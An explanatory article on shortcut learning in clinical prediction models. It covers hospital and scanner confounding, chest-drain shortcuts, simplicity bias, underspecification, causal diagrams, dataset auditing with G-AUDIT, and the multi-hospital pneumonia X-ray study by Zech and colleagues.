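# Unexpected features and spurious shortcuts in clinical prediction models

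## What a shortcut is in a clinical model

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes information about a patient and returns the probability of a disease or future event. Some models need only a few measurements, such as age and blood pressure. Others use every pixel of an X-ray or an hour-by-hour hospital record. Either kind can predict well for a reason its makers did not intend. Suppose that in a collection of X-rays, most patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) already have a drainage tube in the chest. A program can then identify the collapsed lungs by detecting the tubes. It will score well on that collection but may miss patients who have not been treated yet, who most need the diagnosis.

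The tube in this example is a shortcut, a feature that the model relies on and that predicts the outcome in the training data but isn't the clinical evidence the developers had in mind. Many papers call this reliance the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) recounts that the horse was responding to unintended cues from its handler. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues) reviews 173 papers and concludes that most machine-learning studies of medical images neither report shortcuts nor test for them.

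### Fitting a model and scoring it

Developers start from the records of past patients. Each record holds inputs, which statisticians call predictors and engineers call features, and a label: the recorded outcome or diagnosis that the model should learn to predict. The fitting procedure makes a prediction for every patient, measures how far each prediction lies from the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the average error. In symbols, it looks for the values θ that minimise

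(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the input for patient i, yᵢ the label, f_θ the model and L the penalty for a wrong prediction. Nothing in the expression refers to disease. A drainage tube that lowers the sum is as good as a lung edge that lowers it by the same amount.

The usual score for a finished model is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) defines it as the probability that a person with the event gets a higher estimate than a person without it. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) reported an AUROC of 0.81 on 38,642 patients for a model predicting death within 30 days of a heart attack. This means that in about 81 of 100 random pairs of one patient who died and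 one who survived, the model gives the higher risk to the patient who died. AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not show that the same model overestimated risk for patients whose predicted risk exceeded 20%. It also does not show which features produced the ranking.

For detecting shortcuts, the source of the test patients matters more than the score. An internal test uses held-out data, often a random portion, from the same source as the training data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling such a portion "independent", since both portions come from one dataset. Internal tests can expose overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in a small sample. Collins and colleagues fitted a model with four real predictors and ten meaningless ones to samples of trauma patients. In small samples, its AUROC on its own training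 data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, against 0.815 for a model built on all 20,207 patients. The inflation faded as the samples grew. A shortcut persists in larger samples because additional patients from the same hospital carry the same association, and a random split leaves an association such as the one between chest tubes and collapsed lungs in both portions.

An external test evaluates a model on data from another source. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites a pneumothorax model, trained on the public X-ray collection CheXpert, that scored 0.87 on CheXpert and 0.74 on a second collection, NIH-CXR14. Such a drop may indicate a shortcut, but the two collections may also differ in their patients and in how their makers assigned labels. A steady score does not rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut will still work if the second hospital also drains lungs before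 taking the X-ray. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, found confirmed independent external tests in only 173 of 705 studies (24.5%) that adapted large pretrained models to medical images.

### Spurious correlation, confounder, shortcut

Researchers often use "spurious correlation" and "shortcut" as synonyms. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes them based on which input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. It defines a correlation between the label and any other feature as spurious, however strong. The correlation becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it.

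The standard example is a program meant to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds by their anatomy. Waterbirds appear more often in front of water, both in nature and in the photographs, so the background correlates with the label. The paper calls such a correlation world-induced. If a photographer's signature happened to appear only on the waterbird pictures, its correlation with the label would be sampling-induced, meaning that it came from how someone gathered the data. Better sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water. Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the model is for. If the user wanted to classify habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and the beak the spurious one.

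A confounder is a common cause of two variables. For example, a trauma centre receives sicker patients than a suburban clinic, and its X-ray machines print text on the film in their own typeface. The hospital therefore affects both the image and the outcome, which makes the typeface correlate with disease. Many machine-learning papers call the typeface the confounder, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends reserving the word for the common cause, which here is the hospital. The distinction matters because some shortcuts involve no confounder. The drainage tube is a consequence of the collapsed lung, since a doctor inserts it to treat the collapse. A model can infer the disease from the tube until that link changes, for instance when someone runs the model before a doctor has treated the patient.

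### Present, encoded, used

Reports of shortcuts often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

One is that the data contain an association. A developer can check this without opening the model at all. In *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, the researchers tried to predict heart attacks from the location of the recording device, its software version and the identity of its cart. The AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing, so those three fields offered a model nothing to exploit. (Other marks in the recordings could still have done so.)

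A stronger claim is that the model encodes the feature, meaning that someone can read the feature from the model's internal values. The usual test is to freeze the trained model and fit a small predictor to its last internal layer. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this with chest X-ray models trained only to find disease. They could estimate a patient's age from the internal values with an average error of 11 to 12 years, compared with 13.6 years when guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a model built to estimate age. The disease models therefore encoded age, but rather weakly.

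For patients, it matters whether the model uses a feature, meaning that its prediction changes when the feature changes. Showing that the model encodes the feature is poor evidence that it uses it. Brown and colleagues trained many versions of a model for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), varying how much age information each encoded, and measured how far the error rates differed between younger and older patients. They then compared versions that encoded age about equally well, from which age could be predicted with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life when the sick and healthy patients in the training data had similar ages, and by 47% per decade when the researchers had deliberately made the sick group older.

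Their skin model is harder to interpret. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed more acne in older patients. This pattern suggests a shortcut through age, but varying how strongly the model encoded age produced no statistically significant change in the disparity (p = 0.07). That result is too close to the conventional threshold of 0.05 to prove that age played no part, and the test measures disparities between age groups, not individual predictions. Still, it shows that we can't conclude the model uses age to diagnose acne just because it encodes age.

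### One patient's path into the database

Most non-clinical signals get into health data through ordinary work, without anyone making a mistake. For example, a woman becomes breathless and calls an ambulance. The crew takes her to a large hospital with an intensive care unit, where patients are sicker on average than at other hospitals. Anything in her data that identifies the hospital therefore also carries information about risk.

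A patient who is too ill to stand has her X-ray taken lying down, while an outpatient would stand. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* lists this difference in position, along with the typefaces of hospital annotations, among the features that misled COVID-19 X-ray models.

A worried doctor may order blood tests at two in the morning rather than wait for the routine early-morning draw, which is timed so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour of an order predicts death, in some cases better than the test result does. The size of the record can also reflect how ill a patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and compared those in the fourth class of a standard scale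 of illness with those in the healthiest class. The sicker patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. A model can therefore learn something about severity by counting entries, without using their contents.

A doctor sees a collapsed lung on an X-ray and inserts a drain. A second X-ray shows the drain, and both images may be labeled "pneumothorax" in the archive.

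After the patient goes home, a professional coder reads the chart and assigns diagnosis codes, which in the United States determine what Medicare pays the hospital for the stay. These codes often become the model's labels, so payment influences the labels too. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives an example involving two fluids used to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients who receive the expensive fluid are more likely to get a sepsis code, while only the worst cases among those who receive the cheap one do. Codes that doctors assign themselves are also imperfect. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* rated 66.8% of such codes in four Tasmanian emergency departments as accurate, 4.3% as incorrect, and the rest as somewhere in between.

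Engineers finally copy the record into research tables, and can lose the order of events in the process. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, warn that diagnosis codes usually don't include the time of diagnosis. A researcher who feeds the woman's discharge codes into a model of her first night gives it information that no one had that night. This is leakage, and it inflates the test score as well as the training score, because the test patients' codes also come from the end of their stays.

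### Five kinds of unexpected feature

Acquisition marks are traces of how a recording was made, such as the scanner, the projection, and any text or ruler in the picture. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) describes how a model could classify its training images perfectly by scanner manufacturer if the diseased cases all came from one manufacturer's scanners and the manufacturer is easier to recognize than signs of disease.

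Traces of treatment in an image, such as a chest drain, show that a clinician has already acted. In one experiment in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, a pneumothorax model had an AUROC of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. The gap is consistent with the model using the drain but does not prove that it does, since patients who need drains may also have larger and more visible collapses. This is hard to check because CheXpert has no drain labels. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) first had to train a separate drain detector, and tested it on only 60 images.

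Care-process features record what staff did rather than a measurement of the patient. Examples are a test order, the time of that order, a prescription, and a transfer. Pathak and colleagues list vital-sign models whose predictions varied with the patient's room or the time of day.

A model can use patient characteristics such as age, sex and race as proxies for a disease when they correlate with it in the data. In the X-rays that Brown and colleagues used, patients with an effusion were on average 51.3 years old and those without were 48.2. Even this small difference produced a detectable shortcut.

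The last kind of shortcut is other biology that often accompanies the target, as water often appears behind waterbirds in photographs. Heart failure often enlarges the heart and causes fluid to collect around the lungs. A model trained to detect the fluid could rely on the enlarged heart instead, and would then miss fluid caused by an infection in a patient whose heart is normal.

### Unexpected does not mean wrong

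The enlarged heart is a real sign of disease, and a good physician would consider it when estimating how likely the patient is to have any fluid, but it is the wrong evidence for outlining the fluid on the image. Brown and colleagues make the same point about patient characteristics. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model without this information may perform worse. However, a model that relies on it too heavily will tend to perform poorly for men with breast cancer and dark-skinned patients with melanoma. Explanation tools, which score how much each input or pixel contributed to a prediction, can reveal a surprising feature, but someone with clinical knowledge still has to judge it.

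A feature can also be a valid predictor without helping a doctor. Albu and colleagues cite models that predict death when staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. The prediction is accurate, but everyone at the bedside already knows the outcome. Similarly, the timing of the blood test at two in the morning predicts death because the doctor was worried, so an alarm that depends on it only reflects her own concern. Decisions about care can even make a risk factor appear protective, as with asthma in the hospital records of patients with pneumonia.

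## Theory of why training favours a shortcut

### Empirical risk minimisation

Choosing the model with the smallest average penalty on the training data is what statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" here means the model's expected penalty and has nothing to do with a patient's chance of falling ill. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write it as

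R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], for (X, Y) ~ P

where E is the average of the penalty ℓ for model f over inputs X and their labels Y. P is the training distribution, meaning the whole population of patients and recordings from which the training data are a sample. Nobody can average over that whole population, so developers minimise the average over the patients they have. That substitution is what makes the procedure "empirical".

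A common penalty is the log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. With this penalty, the risk is smallest when f(x) equals P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with input x in the training population who have the disease. The input includes everything in the image or record. If it reveals the hospital, and the disease is more common at some hospitals than others, the model with the lowest risk uses that information. P reflects only how often features and the disease occur together, whether a feature is a cause, a symptom or a typeface.

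### Two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and 300 of the patients at A and 20 of those at B have pneumonia. The hospitals use different scanners, so the source hospital can be identified from every image.

Suppose a program identifies only the hospital, and gives every patient at A a risk of 30% and every patient at B a risk of 2%. Its AUROC is the probability that it gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher risk than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. The patient with pneumonia comes from A with probability 300/320 and the one without from B with probability 980/1,680, so the program ranks 54.7% of pairs correctly. In another 42.7%, both patients come from the same hospital and tie. The AUROC is therefore 0.76, although the program uses no information about the patients' lungs. Within either hospital, the AUROC is 0.50 because every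 patient has the same score.

Suppose the model also uses a real sign of disease, a shadow on the lung that appears in 70% of patients with pneumonia (its sensitivity) and is absent in 90% of patients without pneumonia (its specificity). Bayes' rule combines the sign with the hospital's rate of disease. At A, 90 of the 300 patients with pneumonia lack the shadow, as do 630 of the 700 others, so a patient without the shadow has a risk of 90/720, or 12.5%. At B, 14 of the 20 patients with pneumonia have the shadow, as do 98 of the 980 others, so a patient *with* the shadow has a risk of 14/112, also 12.5%. The model therefore correctly gives the same estimate to a patient without the shadow at A and a patient with it at B.

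Training favours using the hospital as a predictor because it lowers the loss. A model that predicts the overall rate of 16% for everyone has an average log loss of 0.440. The loss falls to 0.354 with the hospital alone, 0.316 with the lung sign alone, and 0.253 with both. On held-out patients from the two hospitals, the AUROC rises from 0.80 with the sign alone to 0.89 with both.

Then a third hospital buys the model. It has A's scanners and B's prevalence.

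| | Lung sign present | Lung sign absent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at hospital A | 75% | 12.5% |
| Risk at hospital B | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| Model's estimate at the new hospital | 75% | 12.5% |
| True risk at the new hospital | 12.5% | 0.7% |

The model still gives the patient without the sign a predicted risk of 12.5%, though the true risk is about 0.7%. Over 1,000 patients, it predicts 195 cases of pneumonia when there are 20. An external test that reported only the AUROC would show a fall from 0.89 to 0.80 but miss this nearly tenfold overestimate, because the model can still use the lung sign to rank patients within the new hospital. The reverse combination, B's scanners with A's prevalence, is more dangerous because a patient with a shadow on the lung would get a predicted risk of 12.5% when the true risk is 75%.

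It is tempting to say that the model learned something false, but every estimate in the top two rows of the table is correct. The model was right for its training population, and the new hospital belongs to a different one. Nor would it have been better for A and B to leave the hospital out: a model with only the lung sign gives 6% to patients at A who lack the sign and 57% to patients at B who have it, and the true figure for both groups is 12.5%. Whether the hospital is a useful predictor or a shortcut depends on where someone will use the model. (The numbers are invented, but marks that identify the hospital also turned up in a real multi-hospital pneumonia study.)

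### Adding more data

Collecting 100,000 images from each of the two hospitals would not help, because the link between scanner and pneumonia is a property of P itself, and a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of it.

Adding data from other hospitals helps, but may not remove the shortcut. If the developers add 1,000 images from the third hospital, the pneumonia rate among patients scanned on A's type of scanner falls from 30% to 16% in the training data. A retrained model that identifies the scanner type would predict a 6% risk for a patient on that scanner without the lung sign. That is too low for A, where the true risk is 12.5%, and too high for the third hospital, where it is 0.7%. The scanner type would lose its predictive value only if pneumonia were equally common with both types.

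### Simplicity bias

So far the model has used the hospital because the hospital carries information that the lung sign lacks. Neural networks can also learn to rely on an easy feature when a harder one would be enough on its own, or would predict better. Gradient descent, the usual way to train them, starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the penalty. It tends to find some patterns before others.

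Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the task of telling white swans from bears. Color alone classifies almost all the animals correctly but fails on polar bears, while shape is nearly perfect but harder to compute. They measure a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone. If all positive cases lie above zero and all negative ones below, the boundary needs only one piece. A "slab" feature, on which the classes alternate in bands, needs more.

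In further experiments, either simple or complex features were enough to predict the label. One dataset had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each able to predict the label perfectly. Scrambling all 249 complex features across the examples did not change the trained network's accuracy, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. Another dataset placed a handwritten zero or one above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify 95.4% of the photographs correctly when trained on those alone.

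One experiment by Shah and colleagues is particularly relevant to clinical models because the easy feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the slab features predicted it 100% of the time. Networks trained on all the features ignored the slabs and reached a test accuracy of 94% to 95%. With the easy feature removed, the same networks reached 100% on the same number of examples. An extensive search over training settings did not change the outcome, though Shah and colleagues note that this doesn't rule out a variant of gradient descent that would.

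The mathematical proof covers a narrower case, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative), trained with the hinge loss, a specific random initialisation, large batches, and at least on the order of d² examples, where d is the number of inputs. The data contain one simple feature, one three-band feature, and noise. After a few training steps, the weight on the simple feature is roughly √d times the weight on the three-band feature, and the second weight has barely changed from its starting value.

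It is uncertain how far this extends to X-rays. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real spurious features are simple, which is plausible because a hospital's typeface looks the same in every image and pneumonia does not. But it is hard to count the straight pieces that pneumonia requires. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that the earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because features are easier to define there, and they define the bias rigorously only for networks with one hidden layer. The bias can also do harm without any shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that, even in balanced data, a model can perform worse on a group whose examples are more complex for it to learn.

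### Predictivity and availability

A feature can be easy in ways that counting straight pieces does not measure. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it from the input. A feature may be more available because it is larger, appears in several places, or takes less computation to recover.

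This separation lets Hermann and colleagues measure how much of a model's reliance on a feature is excessive. If a feature is informative, even the statistically best classifier uses it to some extent, as the two-hospital model uses the hospital. They therefore compute the best classifier and define shortcut bias as how much more the trained model relies on the feature than the best classifier does. In their synthetic data, the intended feature had a predictivity of 90%. Networks preferred a rival feature that was equally predictive but more available, and if it was available enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks showed more bias.

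Size alone had this effect in images. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on pictures of a circle and a square, with each shape's colour indicating the label. The network favoured the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide. They found a similar pattern in the waterbird photographs, where the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or removing its colour made the network more accurate on birds shown in the "wrong" habitat.

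In this theory, a linear network shows no bias towards the more available feature. A ReLU network, however, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is the distance of each class from the dividing line, in standard deviations. A more predictive feature has a larger μ, which is 1.28 at 90% predictivity and 1.04 at 85%. By this formula, a ReLU network is more sensitive to the 85% feature once that feature is more than about 1.24 times as available as the other.

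That figure shouldn't be applied to hospital software. The derivation assumes a very wide two-layer network and little spread within each class, and it replaces the exact ReLU formula with a quadratic approximation. The difference between the two features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the theorem establishes the direction of the bias better than its size. The result for linear networks rules out only the extra reliance on a feature that comes from its availability, so logistic regression can still use a shortcut. In the two-hospital example, a logistic regression with the hospital among its inputs would use it because the hospital is predictive.

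Availability is also hard to measure. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose with the shortcut's correlation with the label, so the measure does not fully separate the two. When the waterbird data contained several shortcuts, the measure could miss one that the network learned later than the others. If availability depends mostly on size, a small hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray should have low availability. Its fixed position and shape may compensate for its size, but these experiments don't show whether they do.

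### Underspecification

Sometimes the training data don't determine which of two features a model will use. Suppose every training image of a collapsed lung shows a drainage tube and a visible lung edge, and no other image shows either. Let t be 1 if the tube is present and 0 if it is absent, define e the same way for the edge, and let the model's output be w₁t + w₂e. Since t and e are always equal in the training data, any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 give perfect predictions. But for a patient with a collapsed lung who has no tube yet, the output is w₂, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

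D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with about the same score on held-out data from the same source. Which model it returns may depend on choices that no one considers medically relevant, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The team retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only choices of this kind, and then ran stress tests. These tests can compare performance between groups of patients, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or edit a single input and compare the predictions before and after. In every application, models with equivalent scores on the held-out data behaved differently on the stress tests.

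Underspecification is a different problem from the one at the two hospitals, which D'Amour and colleagues would call a structural failure. There, identifying the hospital improves the score, so every well-fitted model does it and all of them fail in the same way. Their example of a structural failure is a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious lesions. The surgeon may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a model that ignored the ink would lose accuracy on the training population. When the problem is underspecification, a model that uses the lung edge scores as well as one that uses the tube, so steering training towards the edge does not lower the score on the ordinary test.

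Developers can check which case applies by retraining the model with ten different seeds. If all ten models break down on untreated patients to the same degree, using the shortcut probably improves the fit to the training data. If the ten differ widely, the data do not determine whether a model uses the shortcut, and adding a few images of untreated patients would help more than adding thousands of treated ones. The simplicity and availability results suggest that, among equally good models, gradient descent tends to favour those that rely on the easier feature.

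### Causal diagrams

Empirical risk minimisation uses an association regardless of what produced it. To predict when the association will fail, we need to know what produced it, and a causal diagram records this compactly. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, argue for using such diagrams to decide what data to collect and how to train models on that data.

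The two-hospital example has this diagram:

scanner ← hospital → pneumonia

The hospital is the confounder. Replacing the scanners at hospital A would change the images but not how ill the patients are, so a model that relies on the scanner would become less accurate as soon as the scanners were replaced.

Selection of patients produces an association in a different way:

rib fracture → X-ray in the archive ← pneumonia

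In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 10% have a broken rib and, independently, 10% have pneumonia. An archive contains X-rays of the 1,900 people with at least one of the two conditions. Among the 1,000 with a fracture, 100 have pneumonia. All 900 without a fracture have pneumonia, since otherwise they wouldn't be in the archive. A model trained on the archive would learn to predict a 10% risk of pneumonia for people with a broken rib and a 100% risk for everyone else. These predictions are accurate within the archive but useless for screening the general population, where the risk is 10% with or without a fracture. Statisticians call inclusion in the archive a collider, because in a causal diagram the arrows from both conditions point to it.

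Treatment can reverse the apparent effect of a risk factor:

risk factor → intensive treatment → survival

Suppose 20% of patients with a certain risk factor would die under ordinary care, compared with 10% of other patients. Doctors know this and send everyone with the factor to intensive care, where 5% die. The records then show a death rate of 5% for patients with the factor and 10% for those without it. A model fitted to those records predicts accurately as long as doctors continue to treat patients with the factor intensively. If a hospital used the model to decide who could safely go home, the hospital would withdraw the treatment that made the predictions accurate, and the death rate for patients with the factor could return to 20%.

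Each situation needs its own remedy. To reduce confounding by site, developers can add hospitals where the relationship between scanner and prevalence is different. To address selection, they need patients who fall outside the admission rule; a second archive with the same rule would not help. For treatment, they have to decide whether they want to predict risk under current care or risk without it. They can't estimate risk without that care from records in which every patient with the factor received intensive care.

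One also cannot tell from the numbers alone which situation applies. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) distinguish disparities in prevalence, presentation and annotation, and warn that different sources of bias may look identical in a dataset but need different corrections. Hospital B may have only 20 recorded pneumonias because few of its patients had the disease, because it sees pneumonia at an earlier stage, when it is fainter on the film, or because its radiologists are more reluctant to report it. In the last case, B has more pneumonia than its labels show, and a model that lowers its estimates for B reproduces the radiologists' under-reporting.

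### G-AUDIT: ranking a dataset's attributes

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have turned part of this reasoning into G-AUDIT, a test that developers can run before they train a diagnostic model (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*). G-AUDIT gives two scores to each recorded attribute of a dataset, such as age, clinic or image size.

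Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. The measure is mutual information,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y and H(Y | A) the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. At the two hospitals, these are the average log losses of 0.440 without any information and 0.354 with the hospital, so knowing the hospital removes about 19% of the uncertainty. G-AUDIT also adjusts the figure for chance and for the number of categories.

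Detectability is how well a program can recover an attribute from the input. An attribute that leaves no trace in the image can't mislead an image model, even if it predicts the label. To measure detectability, the auditors train a separate network to predict the attribute, test it only on images it did not train on, and compute the mutual information between the true and predicted values.

How the auditors do this depends on the causal direction. A disease changes the image, so a network could guess an attribute correlated with the disease by recognizing the disease itself. To prevent this, the auditors train one network on patients with the disease and another on patients without it. When the input instead influences the label, as a patient's condition influences later death, splitting by label would create spurious associations, because death is a collider. Among patients who died, for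 instance, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in general.

Drenkow and colleagues tested the method on images, text and tables. For images, they used the 25,331 training photographs from ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin lesion images, and the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
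|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes at the top have no medical meaning but can be proxies for the camera or the clinic. They remained detectable even after the auditors resized every image to the same dimensions. Skin color was moderately detectable but uninformative about the label in this dataset. Age was informative, though it was hard to detect from the image.

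Raw utility scores have no natural scale, so it is hard to tell whether a utility of 0.05 is small. The auditors therefore add an artificial mark that a model can always detect, such as a watermark, and vary how closely it follows the label in the training images. They then test on images where the mark always indicates the wrong answer. When the mark had the same utility as the year or the image size, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This test is deliberately harsh, since few hospitals will have a perfectly reversed association, and Drenkow and colleagues describe the result as an approximate upper bound.

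The text came from 5,201 passages in Johns Hopkins medical notes, each containing a word that may or may not be stigmatizing. "The patient claims to brush" casts doubt on the patient, whereas "insurance claims" does not. For passages about compliance with treatment and about appearance or demeanor, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics and gynecology patients were women and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black. In passages about credibility, all three attributes had low utility, though sex was easier to detect there than any attribute in the other text tasks.

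The table held 34,386 intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a public database, with 40 features from the first 24 hours, and the task was to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. This is less surprising than the skin result, since the table marks a missing temperature with an explicit placeholder. Ventilator use and drugs that support blood pressure were also highly detectable. Attributes with higher detectability scores tended to be easier to recover from a separately trained mortality model, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.92 across six types of audit model. In the worst case, some attributes could lower the AUROC by as much as 0.2, assuming that the model detected them perfectly.

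An attribute that scores high on both measures may be a shortcut or a real sign of disease, and Drenkow and colleagues leave it to clinicians to say which. There is better evidence that the method finds shortcuts when they exist. In a comparison with hundreds of trained networks, an earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably picked out nearly imperceptible artefacts that biased models.

### From candidates to a particular model

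An audit can rank only the features that someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that their audit would have found chest drains in pneumothorax images automatically, but it could not have ranked drains in CheXpert without drain labels. The same applies to any typeface, positioning habit or mark that no one has noticed.

Even a complete list of the features that reveal the hospital would not show which ones a given model uses. At hospital A, the scanner, the typeface and the patient's position may all reveal the hospital, and a model could rely on any of them or on a mixture, so deleting the typeface might not change its predictions. D'Amour and colleagues found that two models that differ only in their random seed can encode distinct shortcuts, so even two separately trained copies of one product may use different features. Theory explains why training at hospitals A and B would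 favour a model that identifies the hospital, but researchers have to examine the trained model to learn whether it does so, and from which pixels.

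## Investigations of trained image models

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers suspected that a neural network trained on two of these sources would learn to tell them apart and use the difference in pneumonia prevalence to make its predictions.

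The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on patients who were not in its training data. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Training data | Both sources pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

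The network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it performed about as well as a network trained only on that hospital's data. Its advantage came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana looks like damage done by the shortcut, but much of it comes from the inflated starting point. Indiana is a single source, so the test there has no easy pairs, and 0.815 is higher than the same network's score within Mount Sinai or within NIH. It is also higher than either single-hospital network managed in Indiana. (Only 39 Indiana images were positive, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885.)

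Zech and colleagues found better evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia by setting the prevalence at each hospital themselves. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Internal AUROC | Indiana AUROC |
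|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals grew, regardless of which hospital had the higher rate. The Indiana score fell, which suggests that the networks also became worse at detecting pneumonia in the lungs, but this is less certain than the internal result because the Indiana confidence intervals overlap.

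To learn how a network could recognise a hospital, the researchers trained another network solely for that task. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. A heat map highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because many other parts of the image also revealed it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 could each identify the source on its own with at least 95% certainty.

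Image models can learn shortcuts even when all their training images come from one hospital. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went back and looked at the images. Among patients who had portable X-rays, 41.1% of those on the wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department, so a model could use the department to help predict pneumonia.

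The rival explanation is that the sources differed in their labels and patients. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a more liberal criterion than the other two sources used. Most of its images were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. These differences could explain why the networks trained at a single hospital did worse at each other's hospitals. They can't explain the results of the experiment with chosen prevalences, because the hospitals and labelling methods stayed the same.

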